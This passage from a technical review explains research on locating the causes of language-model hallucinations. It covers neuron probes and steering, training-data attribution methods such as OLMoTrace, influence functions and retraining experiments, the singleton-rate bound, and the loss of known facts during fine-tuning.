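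The classifier therefore seems to detect a signal that many neurons share, and the H-neurons are one of many possible samples of those neurons. This matters little for detection, but a lot for anyone who hopes to fix hallucinations by editing only the H-neurons.

Cavus and colleagues also switched the neurons off and measured accuracy, with these results:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons off |
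|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

They interpret the drop in accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. This is probably right, since the drop is statistically significant and switching off random neurons produced a smaller one. But if these neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should have made the model more accurate, or at least no less accurate.

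One possible explanation is that the neurons promote answering in general, as Gao and colleagues suggest, so the model might decline more often without them. Cavus and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer. A refusal would therefore lower the score if it replaced a correct answer, but leave it unchanged if it replaced a false one. The number of false answers could have fallen without the table showing it.

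Switching the neurons off could also have damaged the model's general abilities. Cavus and colleagues didn't test for this and call such a test the most important next step. Accuracy dropped slightly when they doubled the neurons' activity, which fits this explanation because it suggests that disturbing the neurons in either direction does some harm. Reporting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately would help a lot in deciding between the two explanations.

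The way Cavus and colleagues scored refusals may also have affected which neurons they found. Gao and colleagues excluded questions the model declined to answer, but Cavus and colleagues could count a question as "hallucinated" if the model declined it every time. Some of the neurons they found may therefore distinguish declining from answering, which is much easier than distinguishing false answers from true ones.

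#### Fake citations

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found no hallucination signal common to all parts of a made-up reference, as there should be if a general signal existed. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B to detect errors in titles, authors, years, venues and digital identifiers. The probes had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own fields, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others.

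Suppressing neurons that the team selected for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%. Suppressing those for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Suppressing random neurons reduced accuracy on all five fields. These results are more encouraging than those of Cavus and colleagues, but each condition had only about 100 references, so the gains amount to roughly six references each. For the other three fields, the same treatment slightly reduced accuracy on years, cut accuracy on venues from 41.2% to 35.1%, and hardly changed accuracy on identifiers.

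### Fixing an error without explaining it

Most of these studies use short questions with one subject and one answer. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tools to a harder case, an agent that operates live websites. At each step, the agent received a description of the page and a list of available actions, with an instruction in capital letters to choose only from the list. An action counted as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. In one example, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the available actions, when it could have clicked "Shop".

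The agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-7B, hallucinated 32.6% of its 2,071 actions. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause because the prompt always contained the valid options.

A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80. Aghzal and colleagues also steered the agent, using the weights of a probe from the point where it begins to specify a page element to push its activations towards valid actions. This corrected 85% of the hallucinated actions and turned 7% of the valid ones into hallucinations. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, steering would fix about 574 errors and introduce about 98, and the hallucination rate would fall from 32.6% to just under 10%. A valid action isn't necessarily useful, so the agent might still fail at its task.

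The team had much less success finding out why the agent made these errors. They first looked for responsible components by amplifying each feed-forward layer tenfold and adding noise to each attention head. Some of these changes made the agent hallucinate, but the results were often garbled strings such as "R-1000000000", whereas its natural errors were sensible descriptions of things that weren't there, such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Causing errors by disrupting a component doesn't show that the same component causes the natural ones.

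Changing several components together didn't help much either. The best combination strengthened all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of three feed-forward layers. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinations and broke 2.4% of valid actions. Strengthening the heads in layer 27 as well fixed 5.9% of hallucinations and broke 27.6% of valid actions.

Next, they tried to find the part of the prompt that led to the error. They took cases in which the agent had wrongly chosen "Search", added noise to parts of the prompt, and then restored individual activations. Restoring activations for the list of actions recovered up to 36 percentage points of the probability of "Search", compared with less than 2 points for the task description. But the list is long, and the experiment doesn't show what about it leads the agent to invent a search box. The important part of the prompt also varied from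 step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element earlier, and it could copy the element from its history even when noise had made the list unreadable.

Patching works best with two prompts that differ in only one respect, like the questions about LeBron James and Wilson Brown. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the action the agent had correctly chosen, but only 38% of these deletions led to a hallucination. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and they were often on quite different pages, so further comparison made little sense. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help, because the features that differed most between valid and hallucinated actions mostly had no apparent connection to the errors.

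The best clue came from the logit lens, which showed that the upper layers settled on words such as "Search", "Find", "Enter" and "Explore" when the agent was about to hallucinate. Often the Chinese word for "search" came first and the English one replaced it a few layers later. This suggests that the agent had formed a general idea of what to do next and was naming it, rather than choosing an item from the list. The evidence is correlational, but it fits the kinds of error the agent made.

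Steering could correct so many errors without revealing their cause because it doesn't depend on the cause. The direction comes from the weights of a probe trained only to tell hallucinated actions from valid ones, so steering along it can make valid actions more likely whatever caused the hallucination. Pasting Kalai's birthday into a prompt can likewise correct an answer without showing why the model got it wrong. An explanation would have to identify what makes the agent hallucinate a search box on one page and not on another, and it should let us predict the result of changing that factor.

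When the team replaced the list of actions, originally in the JSON data format, with a numbered list of the same actions, the probes became much less accurate and steering became much less effective. The change of format should have made little difference if the steering direction simply represented "this element isn't on the page", so at least part of what the probes had learned was specific to the original layout.

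A developer could still use steering as a safeguard for an agent whose prompt format never changes, as long as they retest it after every update. A better way to look for the cause would be to follow up the logit lens clue by adding a working "Search" action to pages where the agent had invented one. If the agent then chose it almost every time, it was probably following a fixed plan that the page didn't support. If it still invented an element, the problem is more likely in how it uses the list.

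## Which training data led to the error?

If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, its activations may show a strong link between the two names, but not where that link came from. To find out, researchers have to examine the training text. They can check whether it contains the false claim, whether it contains the true one, and which passages made the model more likely to give the false answer.

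These checks can lead to different conclusions. Suppose no page in the training text gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, a thousand pages correctly give Honolulu, and a hundred thousand describe his career in Chicago. A search for the false claim would find nothing, and a search for the true one would suggest that the model had plenty of chances to learn it. The error could still come from the pages about his career, although everything on them is true.

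### Searching for the model's words

The simplest approach is to search the training text for the words of the false statement. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes all their training data. The data for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

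The tool uses an index because reading that much text for every response would take far too long. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows it, like words in a dictionary. To look up part of a response, the tool finds where that part would belong in the order. The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup is enough. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

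Ai2 used the tool on a false statement by its 13-billion-parameter model, which gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The pretraining text ended in December 2022. The tool found the August date in examples from a later stage of training, and Ai2 then removed content of this kind. The match is fairly convincing because the date is specific and the examples are about the same subject, but Ai2 says only that the model "may have learned" the date there. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output, or even as evidence that the output is true.

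Matches are less informative when the words are common. If a model wrongly says that someone was "born on 3 July", the search will find biographies of many other people with that birthday. A search can also miss the real source if the model has reworded it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this with program code in which the names of variables and functions had changed. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a scale where 100 means that the true source always comes first. Failing to find a match is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw the claim.

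### Sorting errors by what the training text contains

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched for both the false and the true version of a claim. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts on nine tasks, used automatic checks to find false statements in about 150,000 responses, and looked for the sources of some of these errors. They sorted them into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training text.
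- **Type B:** the false claim was in the training text, or the text contained something true that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** the training text contained neither, so the model made the claim up.

An error can be both Type A and Type B, since the web often contains a fact alongside a popular falsehood about it.

The mix of error types varied greatly between tasks. When models wrote code that used non-existent software packages, 38 to 72% of the invented names appeared in the text that the team searched. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was usually in the text. The team also asked models about meetings between historical figures who could never have met, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Among 100 invented meetings from each of three models, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so few of these errors were Type B.

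The package figures come from small samples, from 25 names for GPT-4 to 73 for OLMo. They are also weaker evidence of false training data than they seem. Some names were placeholders such as "your_module", and others belonged to a file inside someone's project, a function in another package, or a package for a different programming language. In these cases the training text was right and the model used the name in the wrong place. Some names belonged to real packages that the official index lists under a different name, so the test was wrong to count them as errors.

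OLMo was the only model in this part of the study with public training data. For the others, the team searched public collections of web pages that probably overlap with their training data. If a claim appears in such a collection, that suggests the model may have seen it, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model hadn't.

A Type A error also isn't necessarily a recall failure. For senators, the team counted an error as Type A if the collection contained a Wikipedia article with the right university. The model could have learned the fact from that article, but it may not have stored it. Asking the question in other ways, as in the re-elicitation test, would help to show whether it did.

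### Does it matter how often a fact appears?

A model is more likely to learn a fact that appears often in its training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with this count across several datasets and for models with up to 176 billion parameters. The study also removed such documents for some of the questions, about 30% of the training text, and trained a new model from scratch, which gave causal evidence that the count affects accuracy. Kalai and colleagues later used facts that appear only once to derive a lower bound on errors.

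Exact wording matters as well as names. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports fewer hallucinations, on average, for prompts whose word sequences were more common in the training text. Counting word sequences can cover questions such as who said "I think, therefore I am", where counting names would be of little use.

However, how often a fact appears in training is a poor predictor of individual errors. *LMEnt* (2025) compares a model's knowledge at checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times between checkpoints, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

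Forgetting may be part of the reason. Ai2's *studying how models learn* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new facts into the training text of OLMo models. The models' confidence in a fact jumped after each appearance, then faded as they trained on other text. They learned facts faster from exact repeats than from paraphrases, but also forgot them faster. A model may therefore forget a fact more easily if it appears on a hundred copies of the same page than if it appears in a hundred different articles.

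### Estimating the effect of one passage

Influence functions estimate how a training passage affected the model, regardless of the words it contains. They estimate how much the model's loss on an answer would change if training had given that passage slightly more weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer, so a lower loss means a more probable answer. To investigate a hallucination, researchers estimate the change in loss on the false answer.

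Writing $q$ for the question with its false answer, $z$ for a training example, and $\varepsilon$ for the extra weight on that example, the effect is

$$\frac{dL(q)}{d\varepsilon} = -\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Each $\nabla L$ is a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how fast the loss on that text rises as the parameter increases. The Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how quickly its gradient changes. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. The symbol $\top$ means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results.

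Researchers usually drop the minus sign, so a positive score means the example made the answer more likely. Each of the $n$ training examples has weight $1/n$, so deleting one should raise the loss on the answer by roughly its score divided by $n$.

Imagine a model with only two parameters and 1,000 training examples. The gradient for the false answer is (2, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, with no interaction between them. Two passages then have these scores:

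| Passage | Gradient | Score ignoring curvature | Influence score | Probability of the false answer after deletion, if it was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 / 4 = 1 | 49.95% |
| B | (0, 2) | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 / 0.5 = 4 | 49.8% |

Passage B has four times the influence of passage A, although A looks more important if we ignore curvature. The other examples barely constrain the second parameter, so a single passage can move it further. Deleting either passage hardly changes the answer, which is normal when many examples support the same output.

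The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Developers rarely train language models that far, and the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions where the calculation fails. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026) that the standard mathematical fixes also change what the score measures, so it no longer exactly matches the effect of deleting an example and retraining.

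Size is another obstacle, since the Hessian for a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries. Some methods ignore curvature. Others estimate it from the gradients, or calculate a simplified form of it layer by layer, as K-FAC does. Most also use random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.

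### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence the answer

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to an 8-billion-parameter model and its whole pretraining text of 365 million passages. Its method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the index still took up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also scales all gradients to the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tended to rank highest.

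The researchers took 5,415 facts, retrieved the ten highest-ranked passages for each correct answer, and checked whether any of them stated the fact. To estimate influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. For comparison, they tried BM25 and Gecko, a search model that looks for similar meaning.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
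|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Ordinary search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had at least two and a half times the effect on the answer. TrackStar's choices also had more effect in a smaller test on sentences from Wikipedia, where they raised the probability of the answer by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences that definitely stated the fact.

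Some of the influential passages contain useful clues. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage included his birthplace, Amsterdam. Other passages share little more than a name with the question. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California.

The test of influence favours TrackStar, though, because TrackStar ranks passages by gradients from the end of training, which are closely related to the effect of one more training step. Also, if the model already assigns a fact high probability, training on another passage that states it can't raise that probability much, even if the model learned the fact from similar passages. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with very common facts. The results therefore show which passages would affect the finished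 model, but are weaker evidence about which ones originally shaped it.

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers marked wrong, which is closer to diagnosing a hallucination. TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer for 28.5% of them. Many of these answers turned out to be correct alternatives, so tracing an error to its training data can reveal a fault in the test. For example, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, while the model answered "actor", and he is both.

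More often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model's answers were guesses based on loose associations. In one case, it gave English instead of French as the language of "Présent". One of the top passages was a page that repeatedly described an entry as "only available in English". The page may have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about languages. Or it may have ranked highly only because its many repetitions added up to a large gradient in the right direction.

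### Do the scores find the right passages?

To test attribution methods properly, researchers need to know which documents taught the model a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts that it couldn't have learned anywhere else, such as a function that always returns the same value.

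Two of the gradient-based methods worked reasonably well when a single document taught each fact. TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time, and EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, did so 70% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's top 50 results included fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's included 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the test question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. Real training text has both problems, because it often repeats facts and contains many similar-looking pages.

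The team traced much of the difficulty to the usual loss function. If a model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. Once the model has learned a fact and predicts its key token with 99% probability, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The token that states the fact then contributes very little to the document's score, and hundreds of irrelevant tokens can drown it out. Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised one simple method's success rate from 1% to 100% on the documents about made-up functions. The gains were smaller on a more complicated task.

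The team then removed the top-ranked documents from a different dataset and retrained the model. The dataset, which *TRAK* (2023) also uses, focuses on facts that a model can answer only after fine-tuning. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% with the old one. For EK-FAC, the reduction grew from 30% to 46%. This is good evidence that the new scores identify documents that matter, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning.

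Sindlinger and colleagues ran a similar check on pretraining. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported a set of facts. They removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and often those that mentioned only the rarer part. The first model learned 261 facts that the second didn't. For each of these facts, the researchers looked at the ten sentences with the highest influence scores under K-FAC. Only 19% of those sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one.

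The scores weren't necessarily wrong in 81% of cases. A sentence about Paris alone may make "Paris" a more likely answer, and the team had removed many such sentences before retraining, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of sentences naming both. The high scores for sentences with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", are harder to defend. These made up about 22% of the top sentences. The team blames the step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

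Removing text also corrected some answers. The full model got the Czech capital wrong, but the model trained without the sentences about Warsaw chose Prague. According to the team, Warsaw had been a competing answer to questions about capitals. The sentences about Warsaw were presumably true, like the pages about Obama's career, and a search for false claims about Prague would not have found them.

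A newer method, described by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), briefly trains a model towards its own output and, separately, away from it, then looks for the training texts whose loss changes most. It did better than earlier methods on measures of influence. Different methods can give different accounts of the same output, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. It is safer to try at least two and see whether they agree.

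### When there is no passage to find

Outsiders can't use most of these methods on the leading commercial models because the companies don't publish the training text. Outsiders can search public web collections, as Ravichander and colleagues did, but can't be sure that the model was trained on the same pages.

Even with full access, a method that ranks training examples can't rank one that is missing. If Adam Kalai's birthday never appeared in DeepSeek-V3's training text, an influence function would still return ten passages for the wrong answer "3 July", perhaps about other people born that day. Deleting them could lower the probability of that date, but the model would probably give another wrong one.

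The source may also be text that the model wrote itself. Reinforcement learning can reward an answer for its correct final result even if some of the steps are false. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that up to 55% of the sentences in answers with correct final results were hallucinated. After training, the models tended to choose these false statements even when they could decline to answer. The effect was weak or absent for false statements from answers with wrong final results, which suggests that the reward reinforced the false statements in the rewarded answers. To trace such an error, a developer would need to have saved the answers that the model wrote during training, since the false claim may not appear in any text that people collected.

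Some tools presented as tracing hallucinations don't identify the training data that caused them. *HART* (Liang, 2026), for example, describes a system that looks for evidence about a false statement in sources such as Wikipedia and official websites. This can help to correct the statement.

### Removing data and training again

The most direct way to test whether some documents caused an answer is to remove them, retrain the model, and ask the same question. Influence functions only estimate the result of this experiment. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (*Rewriting History*, 2025) ran it on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. To save time, they started from a copy of the model saved shortly before it learned a set of facts, replaced some of the documents that came next, and repeated only that part of training.

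Replacing the documents that mentioned both parts of a fact lowered accuracy, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would get by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either part stopped the models from learning the fact at all. This replaced 17 to 44% of the documents, but accuracy on other facts hardly changed. The models had therefore learned partly from documents that a search for the complete fact would have missed.

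In the same study, ordinary search also found training documents that affected the model. On a set of science questions, replacing the documents that BM25 ranked highest cut the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%. Documents that share words with a question can therefore matter during training, even though Chang and colleagues found that they had little effect on a finished model.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a control in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training a small English-trained model on Persian text, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts with five possible answers each.

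| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both parts of a fact | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| No Persian text at all | | 26.0% |

Removing random sentences had almost no effect, so the drop to 32.4% came from losing information about the subjects, not from having less text. Removing only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer left much of the knowledge in place. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model could still connect the two when they appeared in neighbouring sentences.

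Experiments like these are rare because training a large model even once is very expensive. Testing each of the 365 million passages in Chang and colleagues' study separately would take 365 million training runs. It might also find almost nothing, since a model that learns an association from thousands of pages will still learn it if one page is removed. Researchers therefore have to remove documents in groups, and they need a good guess about which ones belong together. They also have to repeat the training. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from identical data in the same order, which they attribute to small variations in how the calculation runs across many chips. They therefore ran each version of this experiment five times.

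Most of this research is about how models learn correct facts. To test the cause of a false answer, a developer would remove the suspected passages and check whether the right answer replaces the false one, as Prague did, or whether the model just makes a different mistake. If the suspected cause is a missing fact, the developer has to add documents instead. Nadkarni and colleagues did this too, by moving documents that mentioned both parts of a fact to an earlier point in training. The models then answered more of the questions correctly at that point, but not all of them.

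## At which stage of training did the error arise?

Pretraining text shapes a model's answers first, but fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can later cause errors on questions that the base model would have answered correctly. To find out when an error arose, researchers put the same question to several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If the base model gives Honolulu as Barack Obama's birthplace and the finished chatbot gives Chicago, a stage after pretraining introduced the error. If the base model already answers Chicago, the error was present by the end of pretraining and the later stages failed to correct it.

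Two problems complicate comparisons between checkpoints from different stages of training. First, a base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Researchers usually prevent this by starting the prompt with a few example questions and answers. Second, answers can vary by chance. If two identical checkpoints each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, about half of the second checkpoint's errors will be on questions that the first got right. These would look like regressions, meaning errors that an update introduced, even though the checkpoints are identical. About as many questions will have moved from wrong to right, so it helps to count changes in both directions and to sample several answers to each question.

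Even a reliable comparison identifies only the stage at which the error arose. Fine-tuning, for example, can teach a model an answer format, a habit of answering and some new facts at once. To find out which of these caused the error, researchers repeat the stage with one component removed, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with pretraining documents. Most such experiments use small open models.

### Why a base model makes errors

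Pretraining is the most expensive stage to repeat. The best-known explanation of its errors is a mathematical argument by Kalai and colleagues that a well-trained base model will state some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. They reason that generating true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones.

They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are false statements picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The share of items it misjudges then limits how rarely it can generate falsehoods:

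$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model's output falls above the threshold and how often real text does.

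The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$, while the statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate. If the model rejects true statements, it has given each of them a probability of at most $1/|E|$. A calibrated model still puts as much total probability below this threshold as real text does. True statements there can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, so the rest must go to false ones.

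For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. After pretraining, $\delta$ should also be small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the training loss, so training should already have done so.

#### Facts that appear once

The bound is more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues call these singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. An estimate devised by Alan Turing uses this rate to predict that about 20% of further mentions in similar text would concern people whose birthdays had not yet appeared. A calibrated base model produces birthdays for such people about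 as often as real text does, but it has to guess them, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate $\text{sr}$:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

In this version, $|E|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question and $N$ is the number of training examples. The corrections can be large. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.0% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with one million, and it gives no guarantee with 10,000. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated algorithm can reduce its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so with enough data the bound is close to the best possible.

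The result also assumes that questions cover people in the same proportions as the training text does. The 20% is a share of mentions, so the share of people can be very different. If the other 800 mentions concern 100 celebrities, then 200 of the 300 people, or two thirds, are singletons. A model could therefore have a much higher error rate on a test that asks about each person once than in a chatbot whose users mostly ask about celebrities.

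None of this identifies the cause of a particular wrong answer. The bound uses singletons only to estimate how much is missing from the text altogether. A model could memorise every singleton and still reach the 20% by inventing birthdays for people whose dates never appeared. The bound therefore doesn't show whether Adam Kalai's birthday was missing from DeepSeek-V3's training text, appeared once, or appeared often enough for the model to store it and then fail to recall it.

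A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The titles of books and articles usually appear on many web pages, yet models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 paper, suggests that neural networks are less reliable than databases for this kind of information. Errors can also arise because a model can't represent a pattern. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, whether it prefers "her mind" or "his mind".

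#### Does the bound apply to chatbots?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are avoidable, though some people have taken results like this to mean they are inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated in their sense, so it doesn't contradict the bound. Later training can push a chatbot in the same direction, because its objective is no longer only to match the probabilities of real text.

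This is a good reply to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, but it limits what the theorem explains. The bound covers calibrated models, and a summary of a talk by Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, describes later training as "destroying calibration". Another explanation is therefore needed for why errors persist in chatbots.

A second objection is that real facts have patterns. A model that has never seen a country's capital could guess its largest city and would often be right. According to *Innovation* (2026), the strict form of the original 2023 theorem assumes that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true, while a weaker form allows some to be more likely than others by up to a fixed factor. *Innovation* also separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim that its hallucination rate roughly matches the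 share of facts it hasn't seen. The second claim is more useful for diagnosis, but also more sensitive to patterns that make good guesses possible.

The third concerns evidence, since Vempala introduced the work in his talk as "entirely theoretical". According to the 2026 paper, a later experimental study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration. Testing other claims about pretraining still requires comparing answers from different checkpoints. Gao and colleagues found that their H-neurons already predict errors in base models, but they compared activations rather than answers. Hu and colleagues attribute errors to how often patterns occur in pretraining, but they tested only finished models, so later training could have strengthened the tempting answers.

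### Can learning new facts damage old ones?

Fine-tuning takes much less compute to repeat than pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that models that learn new facts in fine-tuning begin to get questions wrong that they used to get right. Trying to cure hallucinations by teaching a model the facts it got wrong can therefore cause new errors.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment and looked for the cause. They sorted questions by how well the model already knew the answers, asking each one 20 times with different example questions in the prompt. A fact counted as highly known if the model consistently got it right and as unknown if it never did. They set aside the facts in between, which made up more than a third of one sample.

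They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They tested the model on highly known facts that they had left out of the training. The facts have little to do with one another, so training on one shouldn't teach the model another, and any loss on the test facts must be damage to existing knowledge.

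In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the new facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated the training without the new facts, the drop disappeared.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
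|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary, without new facts | none supplied | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only, with new facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only, with new facts | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Self-distillation, with new facts | 93.4% | 90.8% |

This is a clear example of the ingredient-removal method, because both ordinary runs taught the model to answer questions in the same format, but only the run with new facts damaged its knowledge of old ones. Updating only the attention layers also prevented the damage, apparently because the model then learned almost none of the new facts. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, lost 11 to 12 points in the ordinary run with new facts.

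The headline figures probably understate the harm, because they cover only facts that the model knew well. On facts that it had answered correctly under some prompts and not others, the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. Training without new facts also reduced accuracy, from around 16% to below 5%, on facts that the model could only occasionally produce. Ordinary training with new facts left accuracy on those facts at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training a model only on facts it knows well makes weakly stored ones harder to retrieve.

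#### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Self-distillation kept most of the old knowledge while still teaching the new facts. The team trained the model for one pass on known facts, saved a frozen copy as a "teacher", and continued training the model itself, the "student", with an extra penalty:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the correct answers} + \lambda \, \text{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$$

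The KL term measures how far the student's token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak.

The penalty seems to work by preserving the probabilities of the likely answers, such as Italy and Greece when the question is about a city. The team tried applying it to just 76 tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. It worked almost as well as before with the teacher's 76 most probable tokens, but had no effect with 76 random ones. Simply keeping the model from changing too much does not seem to explain the result, since several methods that limit changes to the parameters instead preserved only 80 to 83% of the held-out facts.

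The results on more realistic data are less decisive. When the team fine-tuned the model on 15,000 general instructions and responses, factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary training and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. But the test had only 229 questions, so the larger drop amounts to about 17 questions. Compared with the original model, accuracy after ordinary training was only 2.6 points lower, or about 6 questions. The peak came after the third pass of ordinary training, so stopping there would have avoided the loss without self-distillation.

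### Three explanations for the damage

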